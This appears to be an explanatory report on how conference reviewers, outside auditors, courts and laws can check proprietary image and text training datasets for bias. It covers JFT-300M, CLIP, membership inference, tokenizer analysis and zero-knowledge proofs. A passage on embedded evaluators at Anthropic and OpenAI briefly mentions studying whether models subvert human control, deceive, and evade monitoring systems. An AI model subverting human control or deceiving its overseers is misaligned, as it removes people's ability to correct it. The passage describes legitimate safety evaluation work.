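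About 20% of the labels in JFT are noisy, or some 75 million. For example, the algorithm confuses tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues couldn't estimate how many correct labels the algorithm had missed, because nobody had listed everything in the images. A separate test set of 14,000 images gives a rough idea. Its images have around 37 labels each, while an average JFT image has about one correct label. If JFT images are similar to those in the test set, the algorithm missed about 97% of the labels it could have given.

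Missing labels make bias hard to measure even for Google. The dataset has more than two million images labeled as flowers but only 131 labeled as train conductors. If 20% of those 131 labels are wrong, about 105 pictures remain, and Google could use them to estimate the share of women only to within about ten percentage points. Other conductors may appear in pictures labeled only "train". If web pages mention the job more often when the conductor is a man, the labeled pictures will also overstate the share of men among conductors in the dataset.

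A reviewer in 2017 could learn Google's own rough estimate of how noisy the labels were, but Sun and colleagues give no breakdown of the people in the images by gender, ethnicity or country.

JFT-300M was nevertheless important to the field. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, a design that many later image models use. It reported results for models trained on two public datasets and on JFT-300M, and the larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT-300M. Researchers outside Google could not repeat that experiment.

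Prabhu and Birhane, who reported the slurs in Tiny Images, called JFT-300M "inscrutable" and noted that Google had never officially explained what the letters stood for. They also examined Open Images, a public dataset they considered an open variant of JFT-300M, and found pictures of children taken from Flickr without consent. They took this as a hint of similar problems in JFT-300M. The inference is weak because JFT's images come from all over the web, but outsiders had little better evidence.

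### What later papers say about bias in JFT

By 2021 Google had a larger version, JFT-3B, with nearly three billion images and about 30,000 labels. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that they examined how sensitive categories were distributed across its labels in the raw data, the cleaned data, the trained models and the labels that people had checked. Human raters also helped to remove offensive content. This is a more thorough check than most authors describe, but the paper doesn't include the results, so readers can't tell whether the researchers found a severe skew or almost none.

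In the same paper, Zhai and colleagues also report removing 927,000 images from JFT-3B because they were near-duplicates of images in the datasets used to train and test the models for specific tasks. Reviewers routinely worry that a model was trained on its test data, so authors have a reason to publish that number. The duplicate check suggests that the dataset's size did not prevent the researchers from reporting on who appears in it. Their paragraph on societal impact covers only the energy used in training.

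*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), another Google paper that used JFT data, also mentions carbon emissions in its conclusion but not bias. *Three Towers* (2023), which used models trained on JFT, does acknowledge training on "potentially biased data crawled from the internet" in its appendix on societal impact. It adds that using two datasets, one for classification and one for matching images with text, can make it harder to find the source of a bias in the finished model. For a general discussion, it refers readers to a section of OpenAI's paper on CLIP, which reports tests of a different model trained on different data.

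### CLIP: a public model trained on private data

CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, is a better-documented case. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which ICML accepted. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet using 500,000 search queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. They based the queries largely on words common in the English Wikipedia, so a reviewer could reasonably expect the data to skew toward the English-speaking world. OpenAI released trained models but not the dataset.

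Radford and colleagues tested CLIP for bias on FairFace, a public set of faces labeled by race, gender and age. They added seven insulting descriptions to the usual options, four naming animals and three related to crime. CLIP matched 4.9% of the faces with an animal description. The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other racial group. CLIP matched 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women with a description related to crime. Birhane and colleagues later used the same seven descriptions to test models trained on LAION data.

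As in Birhane and colleagues' test, the results depended on the descriptions CLIP could choose from. CLIP often gave people under 20 one of the insulting descriptions, but did so far less after the researchers added "child" to the list.

These tests gave reviewers specific evidence that CLIP could harm particular groups, and anyone with the released model could repeat them. Reviewers could not tell from the tests whether the associations came from the private image-text pairs or from the training process.

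CLIP's private training data also influenced public datasets. LAION-400M includes only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as matching well enough. If CLIP scored pictures of some groups lower than pictures of others, LAION-400M will contain fewer of them.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google trained models on up to 100 billion pairs from a private web collection. The largest dataset helped most on tests of cultural diversity. The common practice of filtering data for quality with a model like CLIP made the models worse on these tests. The models also associated randomly chosen images with "male" far more often than "female", and adding data did not correct this. Reviewers can learn a good deal about the effects of the data from experiments like these, but only the dataset's owner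 could run them, and reviewers still have to trust that the researchers ran them as described.

### One company's checklist answers

Suppose the billion photographs used to train the image generator in the earlier example came from customers of the company's photo-storage service. The table shows some plausible answers to the NeurIPS checklist.

| Item and answer | What the reviewer can verify | What she must take on trust | What she could request |
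|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility: "Yes, registered users can use the model" | The paper describes this form of access | Users will get the model that the authors tested | A fixed version that stays available |
| 5. Open data: "No, the photographs are private" | The rules allow this answer | Privacy is the real reason | The law or contract that prevents release |
| 9. Code of ethics: "Yes, we checked the data for bias" | Whether the paper gives a method and results | The check took place and covered the training data | Statistics for each group, with error rates |
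| 10. Broader impacts: "Yes, the model may reproduce social biases" | The paper discusses good and bad effects | The authors have disclosed the worst problems they know of | Results for each group on a public test set |
| 12. Existing assets: "Yes, customers accepted our terms" | Almost nothing, since she may not identify the company | The terms cover training, and customers understood them | The relevant clause, without the company's name |
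| 13. New assets: "N/A, we release nothing" | The paper offers no data or model to download | The company has documented the data internally | A datasheet |

The reviewer can check nearly all of these answers against the paper or the rules, but none against the photographs. The answer to item 5 has little consequence for the authors. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* even accept "no because the code is proprietary". NeurIPS's *Code and Data Submission Guidelines* encourage authors to submit a new dataset but don't require it, and ask them to describe any restrictions on access.

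The answer to item 9 matters most. Authors who write "we checked the data for bias" may have counted thousands of people or glanced at a few dozen pictures. The reviewer can at least ask which they did, and treat the claim as unsupported if they do not answer.

### What a reviewer could reasonably request

Authors have little time to respond. The 2026 schedule gave them from July 22 to July 27. Each reply can be up to 10,000 characters long and can include new results, but not attached files. Authors could easily include a table of counts, but they usually wouldn't have time to retrain a large model.

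Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Its questions cover why and how the makers collected the data, what they removed, and whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set. If a dataset identifies groups by age or gender, the makers should describe how they identified them and how large each group is. The company could answer all these questions without releasing a photograph.

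A datasheet is still the company's own account, but it is more useful than a general assurance because it contains specific claims that could turn out to be false. If the company writes that its photographs come equally from 40 countries but the generator draws every wedding in a Western style, the reviewer has reason to ask more. A datasheet written when the company assembled the data is also better evidence than one written in five days to satisfy a reviewer, so she should ask when it was written.

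**Group-level statistics.** One employee could label 1,000 random photographs of doctors in an afternoon, which is enough to estimate the share of women to within about three percentage points. If the company has promised customers that its staff will not look at their photographs, it could label them with a classifier instead and publish the classifier's error rates for each group. A reviewer would still have to trust that the sample was random.

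**Results on a public test set** are the strongest evidence in the table because other researchers with access to the model can repeat the test. But the test measures the model, not the dataset, and later training may have changed the bias that came from the data. The 2023 paper *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that larger models offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance. This helps someone choosing a model, but it does not show who appears in Google's training images.

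A reviewer can ask for a replication on open data, a request that suits papers whose main contribution is a method. Zhai and colleagues repeated part of their study on the public ImageNet-21k dataset and found the same mathematical relationship between computing power and error. But they used at most 13 million public images, so the replication could not confirm that the largest models keep improving between one and three billion images.

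Other researchers can sometimes test a method without the private data originally used. *Visual Atoms* (2023) trained a Vision Transformer on synthetic images made from wave patterns. After further training on ImageNet, the model classified 83.7% of images correctly, compared with 84.2% for one first trained on the private JFT-300M dataset. In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Hu Xu and colleagues at Meta used OpenAI's description of the queries it used to collect CLIP's data to build a similar dataset from Common Crawl, and their model did better than CLIP on ImageNet. Both results suggest that a method can work without the original private data, but neither reveals what bias those data contain. To assess that bias, a reviewer needs the dataset's statistics or datasheet.

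A technical reviewer who asks for group-level statistics can put the company's answer, or its refusal, on the public record. If a NeurIPS paper is accepted, its technical reviews and the discussion with the authors become public, but the authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews.

### Should conferences accept papers based on closed data?

Some researchers would go further and reject results that depend on data nobody else can examine. They can point out that a conference is supposed to publish findings others can test. Accepting such papers also makes it easier to accept the next one, as when the NeurIPS ethics reviewer in 2021 excused the use of Google's JFT collections.

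Closed datasets also escape criticism that open ones attract, which gives companies a reason to keep their data private. In *Seeing the Unseen*, a student essay on errors in image collections, Jin (2022) examined five open datasets but left out JFT-300M and JFT-3B because the public does not know how Google developed them. The makers of Tiny Images and LAION-5B withdrew their datasets after outsiders found serious problems, but no outsider could look for such problems in JFT-300M.

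When a paper's contribution is a new dataset, NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) require that reviewers be able to open it without asking its makers personally. The makers must also supply machine-readable documentation that covers known biases, sensitive information and social impact, and empty or placeholder text can lead to rejection without review. These requirements don't apply to the company with a billion photographs, because it submits a paper about its generator rather than its dataset.

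Opponents of a ban reply that it would drive companies out of peer review. A company can publish a technical report on its own website without completing a checklist or answering reviewers. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4 in 2023, in a report that gave no details of how it had built the training dataset. The example shows that a famous company can easily bypass peer review. But OpenAI did this without any ban, so it is poor evidence of how many companies would leave because of one. Company researchers who want academic recognition, or hope to recruit students at conferences, would have reasons to stay.

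The objection about privacy is stronger. A hospital may have no right to publish its patients' scans, and a company that released its customers' photographs could do more harm than the bias a reviewer hopes to find. Images from the web usually belong to someone else. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined 500 papers from a leading conference on medical imaging between 2014 and 2018. In 271 of them, or 54%, researchers had used only private data. A ban would have excluded all of these, including some that were presumably useful to patients. The share fell from 64% to 44% over the period, so researchers were becoming more open without a ban.

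A ban would also need to define what counts as data that others can examine. Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, contrasted JFT-300M with their own training images, which were publicly visible on Instagram. Yet they conceded that other groups could not replicate their results, because those groups could not know exactly which images had been used or download them in bulk. The same obstacles would keep an auditor from examining the dataset, even though the images were public.

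Secure access is a possible compromise. The NeurIPS datasets track lets authors restrict a dataset to people with approved credentials if there are ethical or public-interest reasons to do so and an efficient approval process already exists. Hospitals could use a similar arrangement for scans. It would be harder for a company whose customers never agreed to let outsiders see their photographs.

A total ban on training with closed data seems too blunt, since it would treat a hospital protecting its patients like a company protecting a commercial advantage. But privacy and copyright seldom prevent an owner from publishing a datasheet or the share of women among the doctors in the dataset. Conferences could require both from anyone who trains on closed data, with an exception where the law forbids collecting the necessary labels. Companies could still report false figures, and reviewers might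 trust precise numbers too much. But a false figure is easier to disprove later than a statement that the data may contain biases, particularly if former employees or outside auditors can compare it with what they know.

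## What can outside auditors learn about a proprietary dataset?

Outside auditors have more time than conference reviewers, and some can get evidence of what a dataset contains beyond the authors' own description. What they learn depends mostly on what the owner, a regulator or a court lets them see.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four parts of an AI system that an auditor might inspect. The table applies that comparison to the company that trained an image generator on a billion private photographs.

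| Access to | What the auditor sees | What it can reveal about bias | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The photographs and captions | Who appears, and with what | How the finished generator behaves |
| Training procedure | The goal set for the model, its settings and quality checks | Choices that could create or worsen a skew | Whether they did |
| Model skeleton | The components and how they connect, without the trained numbers | Whether, for example, a filter stands between the user and the model | What the filter does to a given request |
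| Trained model | Its outputs and, with fuller access, its internal numbers | How it treats different groups | What caused this, and what the photographs show |

Cen and Alur argue that training data alone rarely determine how a model will behave, because developers can train very different models on the same data. Around 2017, for example, one of Facebook's News Feed ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread emotional posts more widely. An auditor who had read only the posts would have missed this weighting.

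They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs, because only the trained model shows what people will encounter. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the generator. For someone who wants to know what is in the dataset, access to the photographs is generally more useful, because the model's outputs are only indirect evidence of what the dataset contains.

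### Testing the outputs

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed only black-box access to programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%.

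The test couldn't establish that the companies had trained their programs on too few dark-skinned women, though they may well have. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so auditors can't tell from its lower error rate how much of the original problem came from the data.

An outside tester can't tell from a generator's pictures alone whether a skew came from the original dataset. Suppose the company's generator draws women in only 15% of its pictures of doctors. Women may make up 15% of the doctors in the training photographs, or they may make up 40% and the training method exaggerated the majority. The company could also have tuned the generator afterwards on a small set of attractive pictures that happened to show male doctors, or used a filter that removed a larger share of the pictures of women. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*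 (OpenAI, 2022) reports that filtering sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator, made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent.

A model's outputs can even suggest the opposite of what its training data contains. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of Black and Asian people when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The images are therefore not good evidence that Gemini's training data included many pictures of Black soldiers in German uniform.

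Auditors cannot conclude from balanced outputs that a dataset is unbiased. In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled requests for a person of unspecified race or gender. Users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI made the change in the system around the model, so the improvement is not evidence that the training images had become more diverse.

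Auditors may also miss a bias if they only ask about it directly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that recent language models mostly associated Black people with favorable words when a prompt mentioned race, but made much worse associations when given text in African American English. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who spoke that dialect, compared with 22.8% of those who spoke standard American English. Training on human feedback had improved the models' answers to direct questions but had not reduced their hidden bias against speakers of the dialect.

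Auditors with fuller access to the trained model can narrow down the causes of the skew. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 interface for developers, for example, returned a rewritten version of the user's request with the picture, so a tester could see which words the system had added. An auditor who had the model's parameters could run the generator without the company's filters. If she also had saved copies from different stages of training, she could check whether the skew was there before the tuning. Stephen Casper and colleagues make a broader case for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). But even an auditor who can study what the generator learned from its parameters can't determine from them what the company photographed or collected.

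### What counts as passing a test

New York City requires a form of output testing. Since 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers there to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

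As Cen and Alur point out, auditors must normally use records of real applicants, and they may not guess anyone's race or sex. An employer that never asked for this information may therefore have too few usable records, in which case the auditor can construct test data. The city wants enough records for a "statistically significant" audit, but its rules don't specify which claim the auditor should test.

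A statistical test can only reject the presumption it starts from, so the auditor's choice of presumption matters a great deal. A shortage of data protects the employer if she presumes that a tool is fair, but if she presumes that it is unfair, the employer has to supply enough evidence to reject that presumption.

The same problem arises with the image generator. Suppose an auditor will accept any share of women between 40% and 60% in pictures of doctors. She generates 100 pictures, and 42 show women. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. The generator passes if she presumed it was acceptable and fails if she presumed it wasn't. If she had generated 2,000 pictures and 45% showed women, the range would be about 43% to 47%, and the generator would pass under both presumptions. Black-box auditors can usually use the stricter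 presumption because generating more pictures costs little, but auditors who depend on a company's records often can't.

### Inferring the language mix from a tokenizer

Auditors can sometimes infer facts about a model's training data from the model itself. Language models read text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Many developers create their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters (or bytes), finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It then counts again and merges the next most common pair, typically tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore reflects what was common in the sample.

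Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this record in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). To see how it works, suppose a sample contains only English and Spanish, and that the pairs have these invented frequencies per 1,000 pairs of letters:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 1 |
| de | 8 | 26 |
| in | 20 | 6 |

Let *a* be the share of English. If the program merged "th" first, "th" must have been at least as common as "de" in the mixture:

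30a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 8a + 26(1 − a)

This gives a ≥ 0.53. If the program merged "de" next, ahead of "in", then:

8a + 26(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 6(1 − a)

This gives a ≤ 0.625, so two merges are enough to place the share of English between 53% and 62.5%. Hayase and colleagues used thousands of merges and many categories at once, and solved for the mixture that best satisfied all the inequalities. They needed their own sample of each language or type of text to get the frequencies.

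The method recovered the proportions accurately when tested on tokenizers whose training data was known. It was then used to estimate that non-English text made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and that computer code made up about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's. OpenAI had published neither figure.

The tokens can also reveal unwanted material in the sample. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2024 that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's list were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. Qingjie Zhang and colleagues found in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) that such phrases made up over 23% of the tokens longer than two Chinese characters. A phrase becomes a token only if it occurs very often, so these sites must have supplied a noticeable part of the sample.

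This evidence is strong, but it concerns the text used to build the tokenizer. A developer may build the tokenizer from one sample and train the model on another, or reuse someone else's tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta had extended GPT-3.5's list of tokens for Llama 3, so the inherited part of Llama 3's list reflects OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. The method also requires the ordered list of merges, which some companies keep private.

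For bias, estimates of a dataset's language mix are mainly useful for finding which languages a developer neglected. An estimate that 2% of the text was Arabic would suggest that Arabic speakers will get worse results, but it wouldn't show how that text portrayed women. Such estimates reveal even less about image datasets. An auditor could examine the tokenizer that processes an image generator's prompts, but developers often borrow that component, as Stable Diffusion's did from OpenAI, so it may not reflect their own data.

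### Was this text in the training data?

A membership inference test estimates whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Such tests usually assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Weijia Shi and colleagues looked at the words in a passage to which a model had given the lowest probabilities. An unseen passage should contain more words with very low probabilities than a passage from the training data. The auditor needs the model's word probabilities, which requires more than black-box access.

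Many of the promising early results were misleading because researchers had often used older articles as the examples in the training data and newer ones as the examples outside it. A test could then succeed by recognizing the date. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr did better than published tests on such collections without using the model.

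Michael Duan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data, and compared texts in the training data with texts from the same sources that were left out. Most tests barely beat guessing. Large models are typically trained on each text only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of words, so a single article leaves little trace. The two groups of texts are also hard to tell apart because a news report outside the training data may quote sentences that appear in it.

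A test that takes more computation does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many reference models with and without particular texts to learn what difference each text made. In realistic settings, their test ranked a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their largest models had about a billion parameters. An outside auditor of a commercial model would find it far harder to train suitable reference models, because she wouldn't know the rest of the dataset.

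For legal purposes, false alarms are the bigger problem. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the text. They recommend inserting test text in advance. A publisher could write 1,000 versions of a random sentence, publish one picked at random, and later check which version the model assigns the highest probability. If the model was not trained on the page, the published version has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This works well for a publisher who plans ahead, but not for text that is already online.

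Auditors have much stronger proof of what a dataset contains if they can get a model to reproduce its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 querying ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 passages that matched text on the web word for word. Images are harder to recover. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found 94 close copies. They could do this because the training data were public. Models also memorize duplicated items most readily, so the recovered items are a poor sample of the full dataset.

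These tests show whether an item was in the dataset, but bias is a matter of proportions. An auditor could try to compare proportions by testing many items from two groups. Suppose a developer used 60% of the online biographies of men and 40% of those of women, and the auditor's test correctly flags 5% of the biographies that were in the data and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 3.4% of the men's biographies and 2.6% of the women's. With 1,000 biographies from each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 7,000 from each for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the men's biographies were also more repetitive or more widely quoted, the test might flag them more often even if the developer had used the same share of each group's biographies.

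### Inspection under a court order

Lawsuits have let outsiders examine training data that companies would not otherwise show them. In the United States, each side in a civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other, and several authors and publishers have done so in copyright cases.

In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in San Francisco in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. According to The Hollywood Reporter, OpenAI would provide the data at its office on a secure computer without an internet connection. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes on a computer under restrictions but could not copy any of the data.

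The New York Times and the Daily News had somewhat better tools in their New York case against OpenAI. The company gave them two virtual machines (computers simulated on larger ones) with enough power to search the data. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use them to work out where their articles had gone. Their experts had to redo about a week of work. The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI replied that a settings change the newspapers had requested caused the loss.

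The incident shows how much an inspection depends on the owner's computers and staff, even when a judge supervises it. A bias auditor would have the same problem on a larger scale. Newspapers can search for their own articles because they have the text, but an auditor looking for a skew has to label and count the people in a large sample, so she needs to install classifiers, check their errors by hand and save her results.

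Litigation can establish facts that no test of a model's outputs would reveal. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and he named the online libraries they came from. An auditor could study the catalogs of such libraries to see which languages and authors they favor, but would also need to know which books the company had used for training.

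Parties to a lawsuit can inspect only what bears on their claims. A copyright plaintiff has to show copying, so she has no reason to count how many of the doctors in a dataset are women. Plaintiffs in discrimination cases may never need to examine the training data either, because they can often rely on the software's decisions, which affect them directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that a company's screening software unfairly rejected older people, and a federal judge in California let the age claim go forward as a collective action in 2025. Courts also usually keep trade secrets confidential, so what the parties' experts find may stay sealed.

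### Secure research environments

Medical researchers have a more orderly way of studying data they aren't allowed to take away. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, they write their analysis programs using dummy data. The platform then runs the programs on the real records of tens of millions of patients and releases only summary results, after staff have checked that the results identify nobody. Researchers never browse the records, and the platform keeps a public log of the programs it runs.

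A company could let auditors study its photographs without seeing them. An auditor would submit a program that finds doctors, classifies them as men or women and returns two totals. This would suit a company that has promised customers not to show their pictures to strangers. But the auditor would struggle to measure the program's errors without looking at any pictures. The company could show the auditor a small sample from customers who had agreed to it, although those pictures might not be typical of the rest.

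Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If a program counts the women in a set of photographs and then repeats the count without one customer's pictures, the difference is the number of women in that customer's pictures. Operators can prevent this by adding a small random error to every result. An error of 14 or so would hardly change a count of 4,000 female doctors, but it would make a count of the four or five pilots from a small ethnic group useless. Audits would therefore be least reliable for the small groups that most need them.

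Some researchers have a legal right to data held by companies. Cen and Alur note that the European Union's Digital Services Act provides special access to platforms' data and systems. Approved researchers can ask very large platforms and search engines for data to study broad risks to society, though they may have to analyze sensitive data in a secure environment. The law applies to those services rather than to model developers as such, so it would not cover most proprietary training datasets.

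### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators are there to answer different questions from a dataset auditor's, though their access sounds like what such an auditor would want.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It gave commercially sensitive "training information" as an example of what the company can't publish, and said outsiders with deep access could examine such material and report their conclusions. Dmytro Sizov reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that the six METR staff have internal tools roughly on par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories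 such as customer data and model architecture.

The evaluators may therefore see a good deal about training, but their task is to assess Anthropic's safety practices and the risks of its models. Anthropic has not presented the arrangement as an audit of who appears in its training data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it had to leave out, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment. Auditors examining a dataset on the same terms might be able to report that it was badly skewed but not publish the counts.

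OpenAI's embedded assessment program can include access to training data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement as listing "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each assessment needs. The initial assessments concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards, and none of the four organizations has dataset bias as its stated focus.

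- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. They will see training data relevant to that.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, and expects to test the systems that monitor models.
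- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

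In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, an outside researcher who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the program's four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations. For a bias audit, conversations with employees would matter as much as the files, because an engineer may remember that a filter removed too many pictures of women even if nobody wrote it down.

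GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, controls on what those agents can do, and alignment. This choice seems to reflect priorities in AI safety more than any technical obstacle. An evaluator who already has access to part of the training data could count the people in it with little extra access, but the company would have to agree to add that count to the assessment.

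### Cryptographic proofs

An owner who chooses what auditors see can mislead them. Cryptographers have been working on ways to reduce this risk, mainly using zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data used in it.

Suppose the company wants to prove that 41% of the doctors in its photographs are women. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. The code reveals nothing about the photographs, but the company can't later swap any of them without being caught. It then publishes a proof that it trained the generator on the committed photographs. Finally, it publishes the 41% figure with a proof that it calculated the figure from the same photographs. Anyone with a computer can verify the proofs.

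Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system of this kind for *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). They used it to audit recommendation systems and image classifiers, including checks for copyrighted material and censorship. A dataset audit needs the proof of training because, without it, a company could commit to a balanced set of photographs and train its generator on a different one.

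A developer can prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset without revealing the data, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computing time. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each training step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove, although anyone could check the result in a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving one pass through a billion photographs, or 62.5 million steps, would take nearly 1,800 years. More computers and better methods would shorten this, but image generators usually have far more than 10 million parameters, which would lengthen it.

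Proofs about a finished model have been produced at a larger scale than proofs of training because they don't have to cover the training itself. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang report in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A company could use such proofs to show that its answers on a public bias test came from the model it had committed to, not from a less biased substitute. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 answers would take about 104 days on one machine.

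Olive Franzese and colleagues designed *OATH* (2024) to make fairness proofs more efficient. It lets a company prove that a classifier treats groups similarly without revealing the model, and it works for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Like an ordinary black-box test, the proof concerns the model's decisions, so it does not establish who appears in the training data.

None of these proofs can correct a wrong label. If the company's classifier mistakes many female nurses for doctors, the proof will confirm that the program counted 41%, but that figure will be too high. To find such errors, an outside auditor would still have to look at a random sample of the photographs and check their labels.

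## What must companies disclose about training data, and is it enough to check for bias?

Outside auditors depend mostly on what a company chooses to show them, but two laws now require companies to describe their training data publicly. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Both laws are mainly about where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and neither requires a company to count the people in its data.

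### The EU's summary of training content

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty applies to models released since August 2, 2025, including open-source ones, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

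Providers first report the size of their training data by ticking one of three bands. For images, the bands are under a million, a million to a billion, and over a billion. The top band for text is 10 trillion tokens or more. Maynard compared eleven summaries and found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters were all in the same band.

Providers then describe the languages in the data and list their sources. The level of detail depends on the kind of source:

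| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Private datasets from others | Names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
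| Data the provider scraped | The crawler's name and behavior, the dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its services |
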